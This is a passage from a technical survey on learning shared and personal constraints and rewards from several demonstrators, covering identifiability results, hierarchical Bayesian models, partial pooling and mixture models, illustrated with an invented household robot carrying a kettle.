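In a crossed design, several people do the same set of tasks. If the costs of person and errand simply add up, the robot doesn't need to see every combination, only enough overlap to connect all the people and errands, directly or through one another. For four people and three errands, six well-chosen combinations out of twelve can be enough to determine the costs, apart from a constant that can move between people and errands. But a sum of separate costs cannot represent a rule for one person on one errand, like the one in the last row of the table. To find all such rules, the robot has to see all twelve combinations.

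The rule must also affect the path on some of the trips. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) builds on the standard conditions for an optimal path under constraints. These conditions give each constraint a multiplier that measures how strongly it affects the path, and the multiplier is zero wherever the path stays strictly inside the limit. If Ben carries a pan from the stove to the sink without going near the corner, the trip fills in the missing combination in the table, but the robot learns nothing about his corner rule.

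### Several experts in different environments

There is a formal counterpart to this argument for rewards. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier result about a single expert. In the maximum-entropy setting, an expert with policy π is optimal for every reward of the form

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s'),$$

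where T gives the transition probabilities, λ is the weight on varied behavior, and v can be any function of the state. One expert in one environment therefore leaves one free number per state, however long the learner watches.

A second expert who has the same reward but acts in an environment with different transitions satisfies the same formula with a different v. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r and leaves a linear system for the two unknown functions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of that system has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The condition held on a 100-cell grid for two environments that differed only in how often a move ended in a random neighboring cell. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one discounts the future more than the other.

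The subtraction works only because the experts share a reward. If Ana and Ben want different things, r does not drop out, and Ben's behavior does not determine what Ana wants. Rolland and colleagues note that a single expert who adapts to a changing environment would work as well as several. A robot could therefore watch Ana before and after someone moves the furniture, do the same for Ben, and compare the two. This is again a crossed design, with each person observed in each environment. The theorem is about rewards, however, and does not split constraints into shared and personal parts.

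If part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, the learner can never recover the full reward, however many experts it observes. For example, if a child wanders in and out of the corner independently of everyone else, no choice of Ana's can show how much she values the child being elsewhere. The learner may still be able to predict behavior. In one experiment on a 400-state grid with changing wind, the reward remained ambiguous, but experts from four environments with different winds were enough to predict the best behavior under any other wind distribution.

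These results assume exact knowledge of each expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the rank condition can be misleading when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. In their two-state example, actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and almost none in the other. The rank condition holds, but the experts' behavior hardly depends on their reward, so even the true reward with its sign reversed explains that behavior almost perfectly. The reversed reward performs very badly in a third environment, where actions do control the next state. They therefore measure how far the environments differ, using the angles between the sets of reward changes that leave expert behavior unchanged in each one, and guarantee that the learned reward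 transfers when the difference is large enough.

If the learner can choose the environment, it can request demonstrations where they would be most informative. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment where it should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In the paper's experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines. For the kitchen, this suggests asking Ana for one trip with the usual way blocked before recording her fiftieth ordinary trip. However, the method learns rewards rather than constraints, and it assumes that all demonstrations follow the same reward.

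### When a constraint depends on the person's body

Differences in people's bodies can make a shared rule look personal. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the failure set, where something has already gone wrong, from the backward reachable tube, the larger set of states from which failure is unavoidable. For a driver heading for a tree, the failure set is the tree's location. The tube also includes every position and speed from which the driver can no longer brake or steer away in time.

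The paper proves that demonstrations cannot show which of the two sets a driver is avoiding. A driver who always avoids the tree never enters the tube, since every path from there leads to a crash. A driver who avoids the tube also avoids the tree, because the tube includes the tree. Both drivers therefore have the same best policies.

A constraint learner then recovers the tube by comparing the states an unconstrained learner visits with those the expert visits, and forbidding the ones the expert never enters. In the maximum-entropy setting, the expert has some chance of visiting every state outside the tube, so the forbidden set is exactly the tube. The proof requires a perfect solver. Demonstrations of several tasks make it more realistic to assume that the expert covers every state outside the tube, provided the tasks have the same state space, dynamics and constraint.

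Qadri and colleagues tested this by applying Kim and colleagues' method to two simulated cars that had to avoid the same round obstacle. They trained experts for about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned constraints resembled the tubes they had computed separately, and the less agile car had the larger tube. The agile car's tube was nearly the same as the obstacle itself, which may explain why earlier work with agile systems seemed to recover the true constraint.

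In an invented kitchen example, everyone follows the same rule of never bringing a hot kettle within 0.3 m of a child. Ana needs 0.4 m to stop, and Carla, who reacts more slowly, needs 1 m, so when they walk toward the child, the learned constraint is 0.7 m for Ana and 1.3 m for Carla. A model that subtracts a common part would wrongly attribute the difference to a personal rule of Carla's.

If the robot itself needs 0.8 m to stop, it should start braking 1.1 m from the child. If it instead treats Ana's 0.7 m as the forbidden zone and adds its own stopping distance, it brakes at 1.5 m, or at 2.1 m if it uses Carla's zone. Qadri and colleagues find the same excess caution when they analyze transfer from a less agile system to a more agile one, and from a moderately agile system to a clumsy one. A constraint from a very agile demonstrator transfers well because it contains almost no margin.

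The robot may also be wrong about how people move. Zhang and colleagues learn the dynamics and the constraint from the same demonstrations, and analyze how errors in the dynamics lead to errors in the constraint. A single dynamics model for the whole household would underestimate Ana's speed and overestimate Carla's.

To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one constraint for each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that all of these constraints exclude. They leave this to future work. The method assumes that the true constraint is the same for all the dynamics. In a household where people may follow different rules, taking the overlap across people would also drop any rule that one of them doesn't follow. Having Carla carry a heavy kettle and a light one, both full of hot water, would vary the dynamics without changing the person or her rules.

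## How do hierarchical Bayesian models split common from personal rules?

In the corner example, someone had to decide in advance how common private rules are, and the conclusion about whether a rule was shared depended heavily on that choice. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates such numbers from the household's data instead. Its upper level describes which rules are common in the group and how far people tend to depart from them. Its lower level describes each person as a draw from that group. The robot therefore learns something about Ben from Ana's trips, though less than it learns about Ana.

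### A population of rewards

The idea entered this field through work on rewards. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, considered a collection of demonstrations, each with its own unknown reward. One expert may have given them while doing several tasks, or several experts may have done the same task with different preferences. The mathematics is the same in both cases:

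$$(\psi, \xi) \sim \eta, \qquad \rho_m \sim \psi, \qquad c_m \sim \xi, \qquad \pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{c_m Q_m(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{c_m Q_m(s,a')}}.$$

The modeller supplies only the hyperprior η, which expresses what groups might be like before any data. A draw from η gives a population, described by a distribution ψ over rewards and a distribution ξ over how consistently people pursue them. Each demonstrator m then has a reward ρ_m drawn from ψ and a consistency c_m drawn from ξ, where c_m plays the same role as β in the kettle example. The last formula, the softmax policy, turns these into behavior by making actions with higher Q_m(s, a) exponentially more likely. Q_m(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

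The robot sees only the actions and has to reason back to the rewards and the population. No formula gives the answer directly, so Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use sampling. The simplest version goes as follows:

1. Draw a candidate population from the hyperprior.
2. Draw a reward and a consistency for every demonstrator from that population.
3. Compute how probable each person's recorded actions would be under their draws.
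4. Multiply these probabilities to get the weight of the candidate.
5. Repeat K times and average the rewards, counting each candidate by its weight.

A candidate gets a high weight only if it fits everybody at once, so most draws are wasted. The researchers therefore also tried Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which repeatedly changes one guess, keeping changes that improve the fit and some that worsen it. This did slightly better on a small test problem with five states in a chain.

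Two experiments show what the upper level adds. In the first, the researchers divided ten demonstrations of a chain problem with randomly drawn rewards among one, two, five or ten tasks. The hierarchical model's advantage over a learner that simply imitated the demonstrations grew with the number of tasks. The second experiment used randomly generated decision problems, with 20 tasks and a single 50-step demonstration of each. A flat model, which assumes one common reward behind all the demonstrations, could find better policies than the demonstrators' own, and the hierarchical model clearly improved on it. As the researchers added tasks, the hierarchical model got better, while the flat model slowly got worse because its assumption of a common reward became less accurate.

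The researchers simulated those demonstrators and drew their rewards from a hierarchical model of the same form as the one they were testing, so the experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions about the population are correct. The experiment also covered only rewards, not constraints. In the version tested, the rewards of all states add up to 1 and none can be below zero, so the model could not distinguish a forbidden corner from a spot in the hall that nobody cares about.

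The paper also offers a second model that drops the softmax formula, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call awkward and hard to justify. Here the modeller states how close to optimal the demonstrators probably are. The computer draws K policies that are plausible given the demonstrations, works out how much each would lose under every candidate reward, and favors rewards under which the losses are small. For this procedure the paper proves that

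$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V_\rho - \hat V_\rho \rVert_\infty \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}}\left(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln K}\right),$$

where V_ρ is the value of each state under a reward ρ and the hat marks the estimate. With γ = 0.95, values can reach 20, and the bound falls from 6.1 at K = 100 to 0.70 at K = 10,000. But K counts draws from the posterior, which cost only computing time. The theorem says nothing about how many demonstrations the robot needs. After one trip per person, a million draws give a precise picture of a posterior that may still be very wide.

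### Bayesian inference of one person's constraints

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm returns a single set of constraints, with no indication of how certain each one is. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a posterior distribution over constraint sets instead. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, a candidate consists of a map that marks each state as forbidden or allowed, together with a penalty. For each candidate, the algorithm solves the planning problem and computes the likelihood

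$$P(\xi \mid C, \lambda) \propto \prod_t e^{Q_{C,\lambda}(s_t, a_t) - V_{C,\lambda}(s_t)},$$

where C is the map, λ the penalty, and V the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all the actions available in a state. Each factor is the probability of one action. Since the likelihood is a product over single steps, the method can use incomplete trajectories and even isolated state-action pairs, which suits a robot that sees half of a trip through a doorway. The result can be the single most probable map or the posterior average, which gives every state a probability of being forbidden.

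In the invented kitchen, suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that Ana has a strict rule about the corner. One trip around the counter raises this to 48%, and three trips raise it to 93%. With the corner closed, someone without a pantry rule would take the 5 m pantry route only 12% of the time, so if a pantry rule also starts at 20%, one trip around the counter raises its probability to just 22%. The greedy maximum-likelihood algorithm would have banned the pantry outright after the same trip.

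Papadimitriou and colleagues also report that the method can learn from suboptimal demonstrations and in environments where actions have uncertain results, and that it produced more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods. One variant, Hierarchical BICRL (Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning), infers constraints in each region of the environment and then combines them. Its hierarchy consists of these regions and has no level for people.

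The drawback is heavy computation, because every new map requires new planning. Liu and colleagues note that sampling maps of a continuous space is intractable. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains a neural network to approximate the posterior. For each state-action pair, the network outputs the two parameters of a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that represents how permissible the action probably is and how certain that estimate is. Subramanian and colleagues' 2024 method, which Liu and colleagues also describe, lets the user choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that is at least as restrictive as the true one, with that level of confidence. More demonstrations reduce the uncertainty, so a developer can see when to stop collecting them.

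Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, avoid the repeated planning by asking for more from the user, who sorts the demonstrations into groups from best to worst. Each feature of the environment gets a weight w_j and a switch z_j, which is 1 if the feature is a constraint and 0 if not:

$$r(s) = r_{\text{known}}(s) + \sum_j z_j\, w_j\, \phi_j(s).$$

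The sampler picks a feature at random and either flips its switch or changes its weight a little. It keeps the change if the user's ranking becomes more probable, and sometimes if it doesn't. It doesn't need to do any planning, because the user ranks finished trajectories. The user can also say how much worse one group is than another, which matters when constraints differ in severity. In one simulated test, the penalty was 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. Papadimitriou and Brown remark that some constraints may depend on the user, but their model has only one set of switches.

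Scale is now less of an obstacle to inferring rewards. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use the same softmax likelihood as the 2011 model and can infer a posterior over rewards directly from the pixels of two Atari games. They model the Q-values and derive the rewards from them in one step, which avoids solving the whole planning problem to get Q-values from rewards. Their method learns from one expert and does not infer constraints.

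### Adding a level for the household

No published model appears to represent constraints at two levels, with shared rules above and personal departures from them below. The most similar models put the personal part in the reward. Shah and colleagues combine one set of hard constraints with different reward weights. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* writes each user's reward as a personal part plus a shared part, which subtracts a large constant for anything unsafe and is zero otherwise.

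That paper also proves that if the shared penalty is more than twice what anyone could gain or lose over a whole trajectory, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and that a single reward learned from unlimited pooled comparisons then ranks safe above unsafe too. But the rest of that reward can match whichever user supplied most of the data. In simulation, a majority that contributed ten times as much data as the others pulled the learned reward toward its own preferred speed. The paper describes separating the shared penalty from the rest of the reward as difficult and doesn't attempt it. Its method instead learns a repertoire of behaviors that users approve of, all of which should already be safe, and combines them to do new tasks.

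Research on social norms makes a similar division. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) introduces artificial agents that infer a group's norms from what others do. To keep the inference manageable, each agent assumes that all the others know the norms with certainty and comply with them, which leaves no room for exemptions. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) compared a Bayesian model with the judgments of laypeople who saw how others behaved. The model predicted their judgments very well, but versions that left out either norms or individual desires did not. The participants treated norms as shared constraints and preferences as individual, yet they also thought that norms influence what people want, so the line between a rule and a preference may be less clear than the models assume.

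The following two-level constraint model combines these parts as an illustration. It starts with a list of candidate rules, such as "no hot kettle in the play corner" and "nobody in the pantry". Each rule j has a switch z_j that is on if the household shares the rule. Each switch is on with probability θ, the inclusion probability.

The next layer lets people differ from the household. If the household doesn't have rule j, each person has it privately with probability α. If the household does have it, each person is exempt with probability ε. Both probabilities are small, so most people follow the household on most rules. The variable c_ij is 1 if rule j binds person i, and all the rules that bind person i form their constraint set C_i.

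The likelihood is the maximum-entropy model again, but each person now has their own constraints and their own normalizing sum Z_i. The posterior multiplies the pieces together:

$$P(z, c, \theta, \alpha, \varepsilon \mid D) \propto P(\theta, \alpha, \varepsilon) \prod_j \Big[ P(z_j \mid \theta) \prod_i P(c_{ij} \mid z_j, \alpha, \varepsilon) \Big] \prod_i \prod_{\xi \in D_i} \frac{e^{\beta_i R_i(\xi)}\, \mathbb{1}_{C_i}(\xi)}{Z_i(C_i)}.$$

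A sampler like Papadimitriou and Brown's could explore this posterior by flipping one switch at a time. Flipping c_ij changes what person i may do, so the sampler has to recalculate only Z_i. Flipping z_j alone doesn't change the likelihood, so the probability of that flip depends only on the priors.

Suppose θ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, and consider the corner rule in the two-route kitchen. Ana makes ten trips around the counter, Ben three and Carla one, while Dov never carries the kettle. The table shows the probability that the rule binds each person. The last column is for the case where Dov instead makes one trip, straight through the corner.

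| | Trips around the counter | From own trips only | From everyone's trips | After Dov crosses once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Ben | 3 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Carla | 1 | 59% | 91% | 61% |
| Dov | 0 | 28% | 83% | 0% |
| Household shares the rule | | 10% (prior) | 84% | 25% |

Data from the other people help most when someone has made few trips. It would be hard to tell from Carla's one trip alone whether she was following a household rule, but Ana's and Ben's trips make it likely that she was. Ana's ten trips are enough by themselves, so the group's data hardly affect her estimate.

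In a pooled model, Dov's crossing would have given the corner rule a likelihood of zero for everyone. The hierarchical model rules it out for Dov and makes a household-wide rule doubtful, but still infers the rule for Ana. For Carla, the rule loses most of the support it had gained from the other demonstrators.

So far the example has used fixed values for θ, α and ε. In a full hierarchical model they are unknown too, and the robot can learn them from the other rules on its list. Say it has already settled 20 other candidate rules, none of which the household shares, and has found four private prohibitions among the 80 combinations of person and rule. If its prior for α had a mean of 0.2 and counted as five observations, the new mean is (1 + 4)/(5 + 80), or about 0.06. Private rules are rarer in this home than the robot's initial estimate, so when two people both avoid the corner, it is less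 likely to be a coincidence. The odds of a shared rule over two private ones rise from 2.8 to 32.

Substituting a single best estimate of α is called empirical Bayes. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prefer the hierarchical approach, which averages over all plausible values of α. This gives slightly more cautious odds of 27 in this example. Both calculations assume that private rules are independent and that each person's reward is known.

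### Partial pooling

Many careful habits are matters of degree. Suppose the robot measures how much clearance people leave between a hot kettle and the edge of the play corner. In this invented household, the group's mean is 0.5 m. People's long-run averages differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and one person's trips vary around that person's average with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution. If someone has made n trips with an average of ȳ, the best estimate of their long-run clearance is

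$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{k \times 0.5 + n\,\bar y}{k + n}, \qquad k = \frac{0.3^2}{0.1^2} = 9.$$

The group thus counts as nine extra trips at 0.5 m. If a careful person averages 0.9 m over three trips, the estimate is (9 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9)/12 = 0.6 m. If they average 0.9 m over 27 trips, it is (9 × 0.5 + 27 × 0.9)/36 = 0.8 m. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate from the person's own average toward the group's, and pulls it further when the person has less data.

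Three trips are a small sample when single trips vary by 0.3 m. Someone whose true average is 0.6 m could easily produce these three, and under the model such people are far more common than those who really keep 0.9 m away. Across a population like this one, partial pooling gives the smallest error. After three trips per person, the partially pooled estimate is typically off by 0.09 m, compared with 0.10 m when using 0.5 m for everyone and 0.17 m when using each person's own average.

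The error is larger for some people than the average suggests. For someone who truly keeps 0.9 m away, the hierarchical estimate after three trips is typically about 0.3 m too low, whereas the average of their own trips would be off by only 0.17 m. Underestimating the distance is the more dangerous error when the clearance protects a child.

The more people vary, the less the model pulls each person's estimate toward the group average. If the spread between people were 0.2 m instead of 0.1 m, the group would count as only 2.25 trips, and the careful person's estimate after three trips would be 0.73 m. The data can also show that the assumed spread is wrong. With a spread of 0.1 m, about one person in 44 would average 0.9 m or more over three trips, but only about one in 3,700 would do so over 27. If someone's average stays that high over many trips, people may vary more than the model assumes,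 or the household may contain a distinct type of person that a single bell curve doesn't capture.

Partial pooling also limits the influence of whoever acts most often. If Ana has made 100 trips and Ben ten, averaging over all trips gives her ten times his weight. The hierarchical estimate of the group's mean gives her only about 1.7 times his weight, because her hundredth trip adds much information about Ana but almost none about people in general.

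The formula is the standard Bayesian update for normal distributions. *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) applies it to each demonstrator's reward weights. The paper uses a separate prior for each demonstrator and does not learn a population distribution from the others, so each estimate shrinks toward a value someone chose. The behavior in the clearance example requires the 0.5 m to come from the household itself.

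### Reward network distillation

A common part and personal deviations can also be learned without a full posterior. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, do this for rewards, using neural networks. Tennis players all want to win, they observe, but some rush to the net and others wait for mistakes. The reward behind strategy i is

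$$R_i(s,a) = R_0(s,a) + \alpha_i \tilde R_i(s,a),$$

where R_0 is the task reward common to all strategies, the second term is specific to one strategy, and α_i is a weight that the user sets before training. (It is unrelated to the α of the constraint model.) The method assumes that every demonstrator does the task nearly optimally and puts it ahead of personal style.

For each strategy, the method trains a policy π_i to imitate the demonstrations and a discriminator D_i to tell the two apart. The discriminator's estimate that a step came from a demonstration is

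$$D_i(s,a) = \frac{e^{R_i(s,a)}}{e^{R_i(s,a)} + \pi_i(a \mid s)}.$$

The reward networks then maximize

$$\sum_i \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}} \log D_i + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i} \log(1 - D_i) - \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde R_i \rVert_2 \Big].$$

The first two terms reward the discriminator for being right, and the policy learns to maximize R_i. The last term penalizes every departure from the common reward. If all the demonstrators like something, putting it into R_0 avoids the penalty for repeating it in each strategy's own network. The penalty therefore acts like a prior that favors small deviations, but α_i sets the strength of that prior, whereas a hierarchical model would estimate it from how much the demonstrators differ.

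The form of such a penalty affects what counts as common. In a hypothetical case, Ana, Ben and Carla each attach a cost of 2 to the corner and Dov attaches none. A penalty on the absolute size of deviations makes the common cost 2 and treats Dov as the exception. A penalty on squared deviations makes it 1.5, the household average.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, using demonstrations from artificial policies they had trained to behave differently. In one, the policies used 20 strategies to balance a pendulum on a cart, such as keeping the pendulum tilted to one side. In the other, they moved a hopping robot forward by either hopping or crawling. The method was compared with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the same kind of discriminator but has no separate common part.

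| Correlation with the true reward | Distillation | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Common task reward, pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Common task reward, hopper | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy rewards, pendulum (average of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Strategy reward, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strategy reward, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

For the strategy rewards, the researchers trained the comparison method separately on each strategy. The gain on the common reward is very large for the pendulum, where 20 strategies gave plenty of variation, and modest for the hopper, which had two. The personal part is harder to recover. For the pendulum, the strategy rewards improved by an amount only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043), and 16 of the 20 learned strategy rewards were highest for their own strategy's trajectories.

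The team also had ten students guide a robot arm by hand to return table tennis balls with three strokes (push, slice and topspin), forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit back 83% of the balls, and 90% with topspin, its best stroke. The learned task reward was higher for the students' successful returns than for versions the researchers had altered to make them fail.

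The method requires each demonstration to be labelled with its strategy. In the table tennis experiment, the labels were the three strokes that the researchers had assigned, and all ten students performed every stroke. The networks therefore modelled the differences between strokes but not between students, such as how one student's slice differed from another's. Applying the method to a household would require labelling each trip with the person who made it. The method would still learn only rewards, even for the part that everyone shares, so it would represent a strict common rule as a strong shared preference against breaking it.

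### Predicting a new household member

Suppose that Eva moves in and the robot has never seen her carry a kettle. The hierarchical model treats her as one more draw from the group. For a strict rule, the probability that it binds her is

$$P(\text{shared}) \times (1 - \varepsilon) + P(\text{not shared}) \times \alpha.$$

Before Dov's crossing, this is 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.2, or 83%, the same as for Dov before he had made any trips. After his crossing, it falls to about 39%.

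The best single guess for Eva's long-run average clearance is the group's mean of 0.5 m. If the group's mean and spread are known exactly, her average has a 95% chance of lying between 0.30 and 0.70 m. If both are estimated from four people, the range widens to 0.14 to 0.86 m, even if the robot has watched each person thousands of times. To have a 97.5% chance of being at least as careful as Eva, the robot would start at 0.70 m in the first case and 0.86 m in the second. It could then come closer as it learned her habits. If Eva kept a clearance of 0.9 m on her first trip, the estimate of her average would rise only from 0.5 to 0.54 m.

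All this assumes that Eva is exchangeable with the others, meaning that nothing known about her in advance sets her apart. If she is a nurse on a burns ward, or has never lived with a child, the group's behavior may predict hers poorly. A modeller can let the group's mean depend on such facts, though four people are far too few to estimate the effect of a profession.

Reward network distillation could give Eva only the common reward R_0, with no indication of how far she might depart from it. Once there is some information about the newcomer, Gimelfarb and colleagues' method finds the weighted mixture of known demonstrators whose reward is closest to the new target, giving less weight to demonstrators whose rewards are less certain. The method concerns rewards, and they developed it to transfer experience between optimization problems and in a simulated supply chain. For Eva, it might produce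 something like "mostly Ben, with some Ana". The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the mixture always stays within the range of the people already in the home and can't represent Eva if she is more careful than all of them.

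## How do mixture models combine one constraint set with differing preferences?

A hierarchical model treats each person as a draw from one population and requires a record of who gave each demonstration. A mixture model instead assumes that the demonstrations come from a small number of types. Demonstrations of the same type share parameters, and the robot infers the type of each one. If the types differ only in their reward weights and share one constraint set, the model separates shared rules from differences in preference. Shah and colleagues built such a model, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), in 2026. Its clustering method comes from research on learning rewards that began 15 years earlier.

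### Expectation-maximization for several intentions

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) considers unlabelled demonstrations by people with different goals, or by one person whose goal changes, such as someone who drives calmly to the store one day and rushes to work the next. It assumes K types, where type k has reward weights w_k and produces a share ρ_k of the demonstrations.

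If the robot knew the type of each demonstration, it could learn each reward separately. If it knew the rewards, it could work out the types. It knows neither, so it starts with random weights and alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM):

1. **E-step.** Compute the responsibility of each type k for each demonstration ξ_i, which is the estimated probability that the type produced it:

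$$q_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k\, P(\xi_i \mid w_k)}{\sum_j \rho_j\, P(\xi_i \mid w_j)}.$$

2. **M-step.** Set each type's share to its average responsibility. Then re-estimate its reward from all the demonstrations, counting each one in proportion to the type's responsibility for it.

In this invented example, each demonstration is an evening on which someone carries the kettle four times. The robot currently guesses that half the evenings come from a hurried type, who crosses the play corner on 73% of trips. It guesses that the other half come from a type who dislikes stepping over toys, gives the corner a penalty of 2 and crosses it on 27% of trips.

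| Trips around the counter, out of four | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the toy-averse type | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

Suppose the robot has seen six evenings, with 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 trips around the counter. The toy-averse type's responsibilities add up to 3.48, so its share rises from 50% to 58%. Weighted by responsibility, 83% of its trips now go around the counter, which corresponds to a penalty of 2.6 instead of 2. The robot then recomputes the responsibilities with these values and repeats the process.

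With only one trip per evening, the robot could not identify the types. If half the people cross on 73% of trips and the other half on 27%, crossings occur on half of all trips, which is also the rate for a single type with a penalty of 1. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) proves that sufficiently long demonstrations remove this ambiguity. In a known environment where every state is reachable from every other, and with suitably standardized rewards, 2M|S| − 1 actions per demonstration are enough to determine a mixture of M components, where |S| is the number of states. That is three actions for two components and a single repeated choice, and 639 for four components on an 80-cell grid. Shorter demonstrations may also be enough, since the theorem gives only a sufficient length. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the exact distribution of the demonstrations.

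Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested EM on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. One simulated expert always avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. From 12 unlabelled trajectories, the algorithm correctly separated the two experts and split ambiguous paths between them. The researchers had allowed five types, and three of the five resulting policies were duplicates. The expert who avoided puddles might have a personal constraint, but the method can represent it only as a low reward for puddles.

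In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, which ranged from avoiding both collisions and the roadside to hitting every car. The learner then watched a short new drive and had to continue in one of these styles. EM did better than a learner that treated all the drives as coming from one expert and one that used only the new drive.

For a new person, the method computes the probability of each type from that person's behavior, then maximizes the average of the types' rewards, weighted by these probabilities. If a guest has an 80% probability of being hurried and a 20% probability of being toy-averse with a penalty of 2, the average penalty is 0.4, and the robot cuts through the corner. Averaging is correct for maximizing expected reward, but the preferences of a likely type can outweigh those of a more careful one.

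### How many types are there?

EM needs the number of types in advance. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, avoid this by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of types. The algorithm reconsiders one demonstration at a time. The prior probability that the demonstration joins an existing type is proportional to the number of other demonstrations in that type, and the prior probability that it starts a new type is proportional to a concentration parameter α. With α = 1 and 19 other demonstrations, a new type has a prior probability of 5%. The algorithm then takes into account how well the type's reward explains the demonstration. After each pass through the demonstrations, it proposes a small change to every reward in a direction that improves the fit, with some random noise, and accepts or rejects the change.

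Choi and Kim compared this with EM on a simulated highway with three driving styles and three drives per driver. The table shows how much value a policy based on the learned reward would lose by each driver's own standards.

| Method | Average loss | Types found |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 |
| Separate reward for every drive | 0.52 | – |
| EM, at most six types | 0.89 | 3.1 |
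| EM, at most three types | 4.53 | 2.2 |

EM did worst when it was limited to three types, the correct number. It can settle into a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a much better one exists. With this limit, it often merged two drivers into one type and could not separate them again. Choi and Kim saw the same problem with four styles of playing a Mario game, where EM failed to group the trajectories by player even after 100 restarts. The Dirichlet process assigned one of the 12 trajectories to another player's type and split one player's trajectories between two types.

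A better starting point can help EM, so *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) first clusters the demonstrations by their features and starts EM from the result. Other successors changed how the types are represented. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines an unknown number of types with neural-network rewards. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) learns a policy for each cluster, because the original M-step works with discrete states and does not scale to large continuous spaces.

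A Dirichlet process does not automatically find the true number of types. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented Choi and Kim's approach on a 10-by-10 grid. With 20 trajectories from two types and α = 5, the sampler assigned every trajectory to the correct type after 500 passes. In a separate test, it had found three types after 300 passes and scored only 0.46 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect clustering and 0 is chance. Setting α = 5 is also a strong assumption, since it implies about eight expected types among 20 demonstrations before seeing any behavior.

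With three types and 30 trajectories, the score was 0.58, and on a differently arranged grid it was 0.48. Overlap between the experts' behavior lowered the scores. One grid had no blue objects, so an expert who loved blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and behaved much like an expert with different preferences.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove that for a large class of these models, the posterior does not concentrate on the true number of components, however much data there is. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) shows that a prior on α can fix this in some cases. So the estimated number of types may help predict behavior even if it doesn't match the number of kinds of people in a home.

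Zhu and colleagues avoid the Dirichlet process and fit models with different numbers of types. They choose the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + d \log N,$$

where L is the likelihood, d the number of free parameters and N the number of demonstrations. Their model also recognizes that people with the same preferences can differ in consistency. It combines every reward with every one of several temperatures, where a high temperature means more random behavior and corresponds to a low β in the kettle example. A model with a common temperature might represent irregular behavior as a separate preference. In simulations with 300 trajectories of 1,000 actions each, BIC selected the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures in at least 90% of runs. When trajectories had only ten actions, adding more of them improved the estimated rewards but hardly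 helped to classify new trajectories. A short trip by Ana would remain hard to classify even if the robot knew the types well.

### Multi-Objective Constraint Inference

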